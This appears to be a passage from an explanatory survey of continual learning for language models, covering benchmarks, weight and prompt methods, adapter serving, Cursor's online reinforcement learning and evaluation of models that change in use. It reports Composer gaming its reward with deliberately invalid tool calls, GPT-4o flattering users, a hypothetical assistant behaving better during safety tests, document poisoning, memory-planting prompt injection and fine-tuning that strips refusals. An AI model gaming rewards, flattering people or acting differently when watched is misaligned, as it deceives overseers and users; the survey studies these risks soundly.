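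In November the leaderboard still had the same twelve systems, although other tests on the same site already had scores for the newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has made a similar comparison, in which the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a monkfrom.earth blog post about the company's announcement. This is a secondhand report of a company's claim, and the leaderboard has no comparable result. Still, learning within a session improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 that the June ranking may well be out of date.

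### Eight methods on one small model

Continual Learning Bench uses strong models but does not update their weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by Anne Harrington, Nayan Saxena and colleagues, compares eight methods, five of which train or adapt the model's weights, under the four kinds of change introduced at the start. The methods are two that rewrite prompts (GEPA and ACE), two kinds of supervised training (SFT and SDFT), two kinds of reinforcement learning (GRPO and SDPO), and two fast-memory designs (cartridges and In-Place TTT). Most of the work uses one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off.

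| Kind of change | Did best | Did worst |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | SDFT | GEPA |
| Changed facts | GEPA on new facts, GRPO on new and old together | SDFT |
| Slow drift | SDFT on future years, cartridges for steadiness | GRPO, GEPA and ACE on future years |
| The agent's own actions | ACE and SFT both helped | Not comparable, since only these two ran |

For new domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

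GEPA's loss may be partly due to answer formatting. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, and the finance and biology questions require different formats, so a prompt rewritten for biology might stop producing finance answers that the scoring program accepts. A deployed system could also keep the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. The experiment passed a single prompt from stage to stage, so it did not test this ability, which is the main advantage of storing experience as text.

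For changed facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. GEPA did best on the new facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned less than GEPA, but its score on unchanged facts also fell less. SDFT looks like the clearest failure in the study, because its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15.

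That failure largely disappears in a revised test, reported in an appendix to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. Many of the original "changes" in Wikipedia were just new formatting or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly right answers. The researchers filtered out the cosmetic edits, wrote new questions and gave partial credit. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed level with the untrained model's. It still learned none of the new facts, while GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 in the last month, compared with 0.17 before training. The original test had 50 questions about unchanged facts, so the fall there amounted to only seven or eight answers.

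The test of changed facts has another weakness. Each month has 500 changed facts for training and 50 for scoring, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the 50 are among the 500. If they are not, the weight-training methods had little chance of getting them right, because training on one city's new twin town doesn't reveal another city's.

In the test of slow drift, the model read companies' annual filings and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. With SDFT, accuracy on years it had not yet trained on rose to about 62%, while accuracy with cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GRPO did badly, probably because share prices are a noisy reward, so training often reinforces lucky guesses.

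The small test sets make these differences uncertain. Each year has only 50 test filings, and by the end of the sequence only one future year is left to test on. An accuracy of 62% at that point would mean 31 correct answers out of 50. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

In the Gmail test, where the agent's own actions change the task, the two methods ran on different models. ACE's playbook improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen at every length of job. SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step jobs from zero to 40%, but its success rate on ten-step jobs was only 6.7%. The smaller model was trained on a larger model's successful attempts rather than on its own experience.

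Two of the eight methods differ from the original methods of the same name. One is SDFT, whose teacher here is only the model from the previous stage. That teacher has no information about the new facts, so this version's failure to learn them is not evidence against the original method.

The paper also uses the name SDPO for two methods. Its survey of earlier work correctly describes Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO as a form of self-distillation, but its account of the experiments calls SDPO "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers, so the SDPO results are for a preference method rather than for self-distillation.

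SFT's settings may have hurt its results. Each stage allowed only about 16 gradient steps, and in two of the three tests that compared all eight methods, SFT's learning rate was a tenth of SDFT's because the model collapsed at higher ones. A model that changes so little will neither learn nor forget much. The researchers say their results are not a definitive ranking, and the table above is best used as a list of things to check on a larger model. The broader finding that no method suits every kind of change is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on any single score.

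### Written skills compared with plain context

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents benefit from writing their own skill documents. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields (healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work), arranged from easy to hard. After each task, the agent sees how an evaluator scored it and can write a new skill or revise an old one. The paper compares this with the same agent starting afresh on every task.

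Guan and colleagues took the tasks from existing tests, which Asawa considers a mistake. He argues that solving one problem from a mathematics competition does little to help with the next, so a chain of them can't measure learning. To address this problem, Guan and colleagues had a language model judge which skills each task needs, then ordered the tasks so that skills recur. By their count, 69.5% of tasks use at least one core skill from earlier in the sequence, which leaves nearly a third that use none.

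Experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field; the exception was Opus 4.7 in mathematics, which got very slightly worse. The average score rose by 0.078, or 16.9%, and the largest improvement was 0.149, in healthcare. If 1 is the highest possible score, the average gain is about 14% of the room for improvement, less than the best results on Continual Learning Bench. Guan and colleagues also report a "normalised reward", but they mean an average over tasks where both runs produced a valid output.

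To see how much the written skills contributed, the researchers ran GPT-5.3-Codex on law, finance and healthcare with its past context and feedback but no way of writing skills. It scored 0.605, compared with 0.602 with skills and 0.466 with no experience. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having the earlier tasks and their feedback in context.

The averages are equal, but the approaches are good for different things. In healthcare, skills raised the score on tasks that a program checks from 0.25 to 0.50, and they helped with exact answers in law and finance. Plain context did better on open-ended answers in all three fields. A written procedure helps when the output has to follow a strict form, but it can also make an agent keep following the standards used to judge its earlier work.

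GPT-4o also ended with more skills across the five fields than GPT-5.3-Codex (384 compared with 205), but GPT-5.3-Codex used its skills more often. A larger library seems to be a sign that a model is saving a separate skill for each task instead of saving what several tasks have in common.

### Agreement and disagreement between the tests

The tests of agents agree well on two points. First, experience usually helps somewhat. All twelve systems on Continual Learning Bench had a positive average gain, as did all but one of the pairs in ContinualSkillBench. Second, memory that the agent writes or curates has no reliable advantage over plain context, at least while the history is short enough to keep. The agreement is more convincing because the two benchmarks used different tasks and mostly different models.

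A stronger model also doesn't necessarily learn more. On Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 had a larger gain than Opus 4.7, the bigger and more expensive model. In ContinualSkillBench, Opus 4.7 scored highest without experience but improved the least from it on average. Anthropic's claim for Fable 5 suggests the opposite, so this pattern may be specific to Opus 4.7.

Outdated knowledge causes problems whether it is stored in notes or in weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test that covers both kinds of storage. It generates questions automatically from news events, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users, so researchers can refresh it once newer models have trained on the old material. Besides the abilities listed earlier, it tests whether a system recognises what it doesn't know. The paper reports common,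 systematic failures both in methods that retrieve text and in methods that train the model.

A particular method's performance depends much more on the setup. ACE ranked tenth of twelve by gain on Continual Learning Bench but scored best there at fixing bugs, and it helped at every job length in Gmail. The Gmail researchers built ACE's playbook from about 25 to 30 jobs in one application, so most of its advice stayed relevant. In their test of new domains, the playbook had to carry over from tool use to finance to biology, and ACE's improvement in finance faded once the biology stage began.

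The choice between text and weights is also unsettled. GEPA outperformed every weight-training method on new facts but did worse than SDFT on new domains, and this comparison used only one small model and short training runs. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which a leading model learns a long sequence of realistic work both ways.

Newer tests cover more kinds of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, as a set of controlled task sequences in coding, research and language reasoning that test memory and the ability to combine lessons from earlier tasks. In the paper's own test, every task is a small machine-learning research project, and the test measures how experience changes an agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its result. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent does two basic physical tasks and then a harder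 one that combines them. The benchmark compares starting without earlier experience, learning in context and learning explicit skills, which would show whether the near-tie in ContinualSkillBench extends beyond office work.

The main version of *Continual Learning Exam* instead requires an agent to pass each level to unlock the next. This is closer to a real job, where one failed step can hold up everything after it. But it also gives a weak agent fewer chances to learn, so a low score may reflect one early failure more than an inability to improve.

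## Serving and testing a model that keeps changing

In these comparisons, each learner had its own model, or at least its own set of notes. Commercial providers run one set of weights for millions of people. If such a model kept learning, the provider would have to change it for everyone at once or keep a different version for each person.

### Why users share weights

To produce a token, a server has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter and fits on sixteen H100 processors. Each H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, so together they can read all the weights in about 19 milliseconds. If they serve one person, they can produce at most about 54 tokens a second. If they process requests from a hundred people as a batch, each reading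 of the weights serves all of them, and the limit rises to about 5,400 tokens a second.

Real servers can cost more or less to run than this example suggests. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts that uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, so serving a lone user costs less, although a hundred different requests will soon need most of the experts. Each user also has a separate key-value cache, which, unlike the weights, can't be shared between unrelated conversations. Krishnamurthy says that the time spent reading these caches, rather than arithmetic, usually limits speed.

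Private copies would lose that advantage. A million of them would take up a million terabytes, and the processors would have to read a different terabyte for every user. The exception is a customer with enough work to fill a batch alone. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one project, for example, could have them all use one private copy that keeps changing.

For everyone else, adapters are a compromise that takes less storage. An adapter with 100 million parameters at two bytes each takes 200 MB, so adapters for a million users take 200 TB, as much as 200 copies of the full model. A large company can easily store that on disks. But an 80 GB processor could hold only 400 adapters even if it held nothing else, so the server has to fetch most of them from slower storage when their users send requests.

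In each layer with an adapter, the server then calculates

output for user u = Wx + γBᵤAᵤx

The processor needs to read W only once for the whole batch, but it must read B and A separately for each user. With a hundred users, the adapters add 20 GB to the 1 TB of main weights, or 2%. With a thousand users, they add 20%. Processors are also less efficient at many small multiplications than at a few large ones. In 2023 Lequn Chen and colleagues built Punica, a system that groups the small multiplications together, and reported a delay of about 2 milliseconds per token. S-LoRA, which Ying Sheng and colleagues published the same year, served 2,000 adapters from one processor, though with a much smaller model than the one in the example.

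An adapter is also tied to the weights it was trained with. When the provider releases a new base model, it has to retrain a million adapters, which it can do only if it has kept the training data.

### Learning from everyone or from each user

A shared model can learn from far more experience than any one user provides. If one user in a thousand has a certain problem each day, a provider with a million users sees it a thousand times a day, while each user has it about once in three years. But a shared model learns mainly what its users have in common. If one office writes the day before the month and another writes the month first, a shared model trained on both won't satisfy both unless the context window identifies the office. A separate adapter for each office can learn that office's format.

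Training shared weights on users' conversations is worse for privacy than training a private adapter for each user. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and other passages of training text from GPT-2 by prompting it. A shared model trained on conversations could reveal one customer's text to another in the same way. A private adapter keeps the text away from other users, and the provider can delete the adapter on request. The only known reliable way to remove one person's influence from shared weights is to retrain them without that person's data.

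When all users share one model, an engineer can reproduce a fault that a user reports, provided the model hasn't been updated since the fault occurred. With private adapters, two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers without being able to see why. The provider also has to test each user's version of the model, which means a million versions for a million users.

Malicious input threatens both. An attacker who influences a shared model reaches everyone who uses it, but the attacker's input is mixed with that of millions of honest users. A small amount may still be enough. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and most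 of their experiments concerned pretraining, so the number doesn't carry over to learning from user ratings.

An attacker who targets one user has very little honest data to outweigh. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. Learning in a private adapter could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but the damage would mostly be limited to that user.

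### Cursor's retraining on user feedback

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has the closest thing to continual learning in a widely used product. It trains shared models on its users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day. Most other providers release a new model every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

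0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This training is on-policy, so Cursor has to release each checkpoint before it can collect the data for the next step. In September 2025, each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

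In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
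4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If it shows no significant regressions, Cursor releases it.

In a comparison on live users, edits by the trained version of Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish margins of error or the number of updates behind them.

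The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in a simulation, because real users complain. But this applies only to faults that users notice, and a security hole in code that otherwise works may bring no complaint for months.

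This process doesn't help the user who explains something on Monday and has to explain it again on Tuesday. The reward is noisy and training needs large batches, so one person's correction has almost no effect. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would help somewhat.

Other developers can now try the same approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open software that collects accepted and rejected suggestions and updates the model as they arrive. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Krishnamurthy attributes this tendency to training on human preferences, because raters often prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests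 and in a comparison on live users. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no specific test for flattery.

### When the tested model is no longer the one in use

Cursor's models stay fixed between releases, if only for a few hours, so the company can test exactly what its users will get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights kept changing during use. For example, a government institute might test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Its report would describe one set of weights, and would gradually stop matching the model people use. After an accident, it would also be hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning caused it.

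The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from every conversation. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. It also learns to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behaves more carefully during them than at other times.

Its most plausible scenario concerns refusals. Most users who object when the assistant refuses a request have a good reason. Suppose 95 out of 100 are honest. A model trained to satisfy users is then rewarded for giving in to all 100, because the five dishonest users are satisfied too. On-policy training usually causes less forgetting, but it would not help here because the reward favours giving in.

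These are thought experiments, and a developer can avoid some of the trouble by releasing checkpoints as Cursor does. But a new checkpoint every five hours makes about 1,750 a year, and outside experts who need weeks to examine a model could test only a few of them. If the live model is tested continuously instead, the test conversations may become training data unless the developer can identify them and leave them out.

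The post treats memory features as a different and easier problem because someone can delete a harmful document. That does make repairs easier, but the difference is smaller for testing, since a frozen model with six months of notes may also behave differently from the same model with none.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior, and in experiments they are among the first behaviors lost when those weights change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly unintentionally weakened safety, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) recounts.

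Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several families of models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Earlier researchers had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety, but random examples and those with the least conflict did about as much damage.

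The damage was mostly in the last layers. After the harmless training, the signal for a refusal still grew as it passed through the network, but the signal for a helpful answer grew earlier and became stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved unsafe answers without changing the weights. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same quick loss and recovery in a chat model's refusals.

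The effect occurs with more than one kind of training data and model. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in audio models, which could still detect harmful requests after they stopped refusing them.

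A continually updated model would go through many rounds of such training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages measures of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Safety | New subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
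| Ordinary adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| Adapters at right angles (O-LoRA) | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

With ordinary adapters, safety fell by more than half while general knowledge fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have seen almost no change. O-LoRA did little to preserve safety because it protects the directions used for earlier tasks, and refusal was not listed as one of those tasks.

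Most of these experiments used fairly small open models and supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Cursor's kind of training might weaken refusals less, or more if users reward compliance. Cursor's posts include no results on refusals. A large company can also mix far more safety data into each update than a research group would.

### Tests, limits and notes

The simplest protection is to test every update before release. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a permanent set of test requests, plus a fresh set that reflects how use has changed. For each pair of versions they calculate

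D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g is the outcome of request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 12 of 1,000 outcomes change, D is 1.2%, and someone can read those twelve. The measure misses any change in the content of an answer, so Abbas and colleagues would score correctness separately.

Such tests are weakest on rare failures. If a model now gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 similar requests has less than a 10% chance of catching it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, calls exhaustive testing after each update impractical. Small losses can also go unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. A model that lost half a point of safety per update would pass a one-point limit every time and be ten points worse after twenty updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu avoid this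 by comparing refusals with those of the original model.

If a fault gets through, the developer can go back to an earlier version. This requires distinct versions and a record of what went into each, which Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* emphasises as an advantage of retraining in batches. Saving a 1 TB checkpoint every five hours would take up about 1,750 TB in a year. Going back also discards everything good the model has learned since, including everyone's contributions if the model is shared.

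Other proposals limit what an update may change. SafeAnchor finds the directions in the adapters that matter most for safety, removes most of each training step along them, and adds a penalty for changing the model's responses to safety prompts. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and trains briefly on safety examples if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. Only three of fifteen cases needed this repair. The result is impressive for three subjects, but the check and the final score draw their harmful requests from the same benchmark, which may make the result look better than it is. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary adapters, a weaker limit, reduced the early loss of refusals but protected less as the amount of training data grew.

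The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can move from the tested version before it needs a new evaluation, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour. It also hopes that researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update. In the experiments on refusals, however, the refusal signal was still present in the damaged models, so a check for its presence would have passed them. A useful check would have to compare the refusal signal with the signal for compliance.

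Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles that American, Canadian and British authorities published in 2023. A manufacturer following these principles sets out the changes it plans to make to a device's machine-learning software and how it will test those changes. This works best when the manufacturer knows what the software will learn.

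A developer can also leave the weights alone and keep new learning in notes. *LiSA* (2026) does this for a guardrail, a separate model that blocks unsafe actions. It turns occasional user reports into reusable rules instead of retraining the guardrail. Abbas and colleagues propose, but have not tested, putting new facts and preferences in an outside store first, seeing how the system uses them, and training only the stable patterns into the weights, less often and with regression tests. The store would need rules about who can write to it, how long entries last and who can read them, because attackers have extracted private information from agents' memories.

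## Whether the partial solutions can be combined

Abbas and colleagues' plan assumes that methods developed separately will work in one system. Optimists about continual learning tend to assume the same. Their argument runs like this:

1. Every part of the problem has a method that works. Notes store a fact after one exposure, replay and on-policy training limit forgetting, and resetting idle units keeps a network able to learn.
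2. These methods act on different parts of the system, such as the context window, the adapters and the main weights.
3. Their gains therefore survive when one system uses them all, including in large models and over long sequences of experience.
4. What remains is engineering.

Gwern's *Guardian Angels* proposes a similar system for a single user. The model would keep training on the user's text as it arrives, ask the user informative questions, and generate more training data by reasoning privately at length. These techniques all exist, but the proposal leaves open whether they work together.

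### Does every part have a working method?

The optimists have a good case for narrow tasks. Baseten (2026), a company that trains and runs models for customers, calls continual learning for task specialisation "essentially solved". It sees little practical difference between ten rounds of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples each and one round on a million. If the data shift, the customer retrains, which the company considers engineering rather than research.

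That may well be right for a business with a million examples of one task. But Baseten considers it a separate and harder problem to build a model that works as an employee and learns from its manager. A manager explains something once, and no method can yet turn one explanation into a lasting skill in the model's weights. Even with plain facts, the model Cortex trained was far better at repeating new ones than at reasoning with them.

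An optimist could argue that one system can combine methods, using self-distillation for new domains and notes for changed facts, since each did well on its own kind of change in the shared tests. The system would then need a way to tell which kind of change had occurred. For example, a customer might give a new delivery address because of a permanent move or a one-week holiday, and the right response is different in each case.

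The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers the more radical possibility that large context windows, good retrieval and better base models might be enough without any lasting change to the weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. This would avoid catastrophic forgetting, but the system would depend on what it could write down and find again.

### Additive, redundant and conflicting combinations

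Whether two methods work together is a question about four scores. Let f(0) be the score with neither method, f(A) and f(B) the scores with one of them, and f(AB) the score with both. The interaction term is

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(0)

Suppose a model scores 40 with neither method, 50 with method A, 48 with method B and 52 with both. A adds 10 points and B adds 8, so the combined score would be 58 if the gains added up. The interaction term is 52 − 50 − 48 + 40 = −6.

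A combination is additive if I is about zero. If I is positive, the methods help each other. If I is negative, some of the gain disappears, and the size of the loss determines whether the methods are partly redundant or in conflict. In the example, they are partly redundant, because the pair still scores 2 points more than A alone. If the pair had scored 45, I would be −13 and the methods would conflict, because a user would do better with A alone.

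In the experiment that trained Llama on rewritten articles, the model answered 39% of questions correctly with neither training nor retrieval, 56% with training alone, 60% with retrieval alone and 63% with both. The interaction term is −14 percentage points, meaning that the combined gain was 14 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The gains overlapped a lot because both methods gave the model facts from the same articles.

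The combination still scored highest. Gains naturally shrink as a score approaches 100, but converting the scores to log-odds, a scale with no upper limit, leaves the term negative. A developer would also have to decide whether the last 3 points justify producing 350 times as much text.

The result also depends on what f measures. Two methods can be redundant in their effect on new-task performance and still complement each other in preserving performance on old tasks, so a study of continual learning needs a separate interaction term for each measure.

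### What happened in Atari

People who expect the partial solutions to combine well can point to a precedent in reinforcement learning. In the 2010s, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from the screen by estimating the future score for each possible action. Other researchers then improved it in separate ways, and *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of these improvements in one agent.

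The table shows median scores on 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert. The last column gives the effect of removing one part from the complete agent.

| Part | What it does | Score with DQN | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% | |
| Double Q-learning | Reduces overestimates of future scores | 117% | Little |
| Prioritised replay | Repeats surprising experiences more often | 140%* | Large drop |
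| Dueling network | Rates a situation separately from each action | 151%* | Little |
| Multi-step learning | Passes rewards back several moves at once | Not tested | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of scores instead of an average | 164% | Next largest drop |
| Noisy Nets | Adds learned randomness so the agent explores | 118% | Some drop |
| All six | | 223% | |

*These two agents also used double Q-learning.

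The combined agent, Rainbow, did better than any single improvement, but it gained less than the sum of their separate gains. The five improvements with separate scores added 219 points in total, counting double Q-learning only once because two of the other agents also used it. Rainbow had all five plus multi-step learning and gained 144. Medians don't add exactly, and some of the scores come from other papers, but the separate gains overlap a lot.

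Double Q-learning is an example of how such overlap can arise. It corrects overestimates, but Rainbow's distributional part could predict only values between −10 and 10. The true values were often higher, so the complete agent tended to underestimate them. Hessel and colleagues suspected that this limit had already dealt with the overestimates.

This also means that ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, can be misleading. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both look useless. An experiment would have to remove both to show that the agent needs one of them.

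Other combinations work better than the separate effects of their parts would suggest. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, an agent that reached human-level scores on a set of 26 games after about two hours of play. BBF is built on an earlier agent, SR-SPR, with a larger network. Enlarging SR-SPR's network without other changes made its performance collapse. With stronger resets, weight decay and other adjustments, performance kept improving up to four times the standard width.

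The larger network also changed which other parts mattered. Several earlier agents had omitted the target network, a slowly changing copy that provides stable training targets, but it became critical at the larger size. Noisy Nets, which had helped Rainbow, made no significant difference to BBF, and the researchers removed them to save computation. But BBF's advantage over SR-SPR and the effect of more training updates per move were close to additive. BBF scored about 0.45 higher, on a scale where 1 is human level, however many updates the two agents made.

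Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF's parts on 29 games that they had not used to design it. Removing a part generally hurt performance even more on these games, so it is unlikely that they had merely tuned BBF to the first 26.

Later work supports the general lesson, with exceptions. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), a better network was by far the most valuable addition to Rainbow, but Rainbow with only that addition scored 6.3, while the complete new agent scored 7.7. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one combined agent did no better than versions with a part removed, while another did best with all its parts. Many pairs of methods remain untested, even in Atari. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied how BBF's scaling methods interact with averaging several networks.

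*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes Rainbow's success to its parts repairing different failures. Optimists hope the same is true of notes, replay and adapters. But combinations were easy to test on Atari. A BBF run took about ten hours on half of one processor, so the researchers could try dozens of variants, and each network had only one game to learn.

BBF also relies on regularly resetting part of its network and relearning from stored experience, which would be awkward in a deployed model. A provider could do this with a small adapter if it kept the training data, but could hardly do it with a trillion-parameter model that people are using.

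### Training prompts and weights together

The most informative recent hybrid joins two methods described earlier, GEPA's evolving prompts and reinforcement learning. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, call it Fast-Slow Training. The prompts are the fast part and the weights the slow part:

1. GEPA uses the current model's attempts to revise a pool of four or eight prompts.
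2. The model attempts each training problem several times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning compares all the attempts at a problem and updates the weights.
4. After six such updates, GEPA revises the prompts again for the changed model.

The researchers compared this with each method alone and with a simpler combination, in which GEPA optimised a prompt once and reinforcement learning then trained the model with that prompt fixed. The tasks were CodeIO (predicting a program's output) and HoVer-hard (checking claims against several documents). The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent and the interaction terms calculated from those scores.

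| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Optimised prompt only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Fixed prompt, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Both trained together | 43.7 | 22.9 |
| Interaction with a fixed prompt | −7.3 | −7.9 |
| Interaction when trained together | −5.1 | −4.3 |

The optimised prompt raised the model's score by more than 7 points before reinforcement learning but by almost nothing afterwards, because the weights had learned the same things. Using more computation on the fixed prompt didn't help. Optimising the prompt and the weights together recovered 2 to 3 points, but the gains from the two methods still overlapped a good deal.

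These figures measure one task at a time, and the hybrid did much better on sequences of tasks. In one run, the model trained on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions in turn, with 200 updates for each. During the CodeIO stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the hybrid reached 39.8%. In another test, a model that had already trained on mathematics with the hybrid learned HoVer-hard about as well as a fresh model did, while one that had used reinforcement learning alone could learn almost none of it.

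Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to smaller changes in the weights. At the same accuracy, the hybrid's KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. If the relationship in *RL's Razor* holds, the hybrid should forget less. But on tests unlike the training task, it only matched reinforcement learning, so its clearest advantage so far is in learning the next task.

The hybrid matched reinforcement learning's best accuracy with about half as many attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% fewer on mathematics. GEPA increases the number of attempts per update by 18% to 48%, but the hybrid needs fewer updates. However, each update on CodeIO took twice as long.

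The combination's benefit depended on small choices. In a separate set of CodeIO runs, reinforcement learning alone scored 39.65%. The hybrid scored 42.84% with the best settings, 39.85% with GEPA's original settings, and 39.30% when the algorithm compared attempts only with others that used the same prompt. LANPO, another hybrid, shows the model reflections on its own earlier attempts. The researchers' version of LANPO scored 37.9% on CodeIO and 18.0% on HoVer-hard, worse than reinforcement learning alone.

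Finding good settings by trial and error can fairly be seen as ordinary engineering. The result would be more reassuring if the same settings worked everywhere, but the change that lowered performance below that of reinforcement learning on CodeIO made little difference on HoVer-hard. Independent replication would also help, because Lakshya Agrawal, who introduced GEPA, is one of the paper's lead authors.

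Whether a combination looks additive also depends on how researchers measure each part alone. Tiwari and colleagues tested the parts of their finished system separately on HoVer-hard. The trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the evolved prompt scored 10.6% with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2%. With a starting score of about 2.6%, the interaction term is +1.6, which looks additive. But a model trained without the prompts from the start scored 16.4%, which makes the term −3.2. Removing a part from a finished system makes the combination look better than it is, because the remaining part came to depend on the missing one during training.

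Tests of other hybrids provide less evidence about how the parts interact. Tests of the sleep framework and Cortex removed or varied some parts of each system, but did not cover every combination. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that adapters work best as a complement to retrieval and context, although it notes that how well adapters combine has been little studied.

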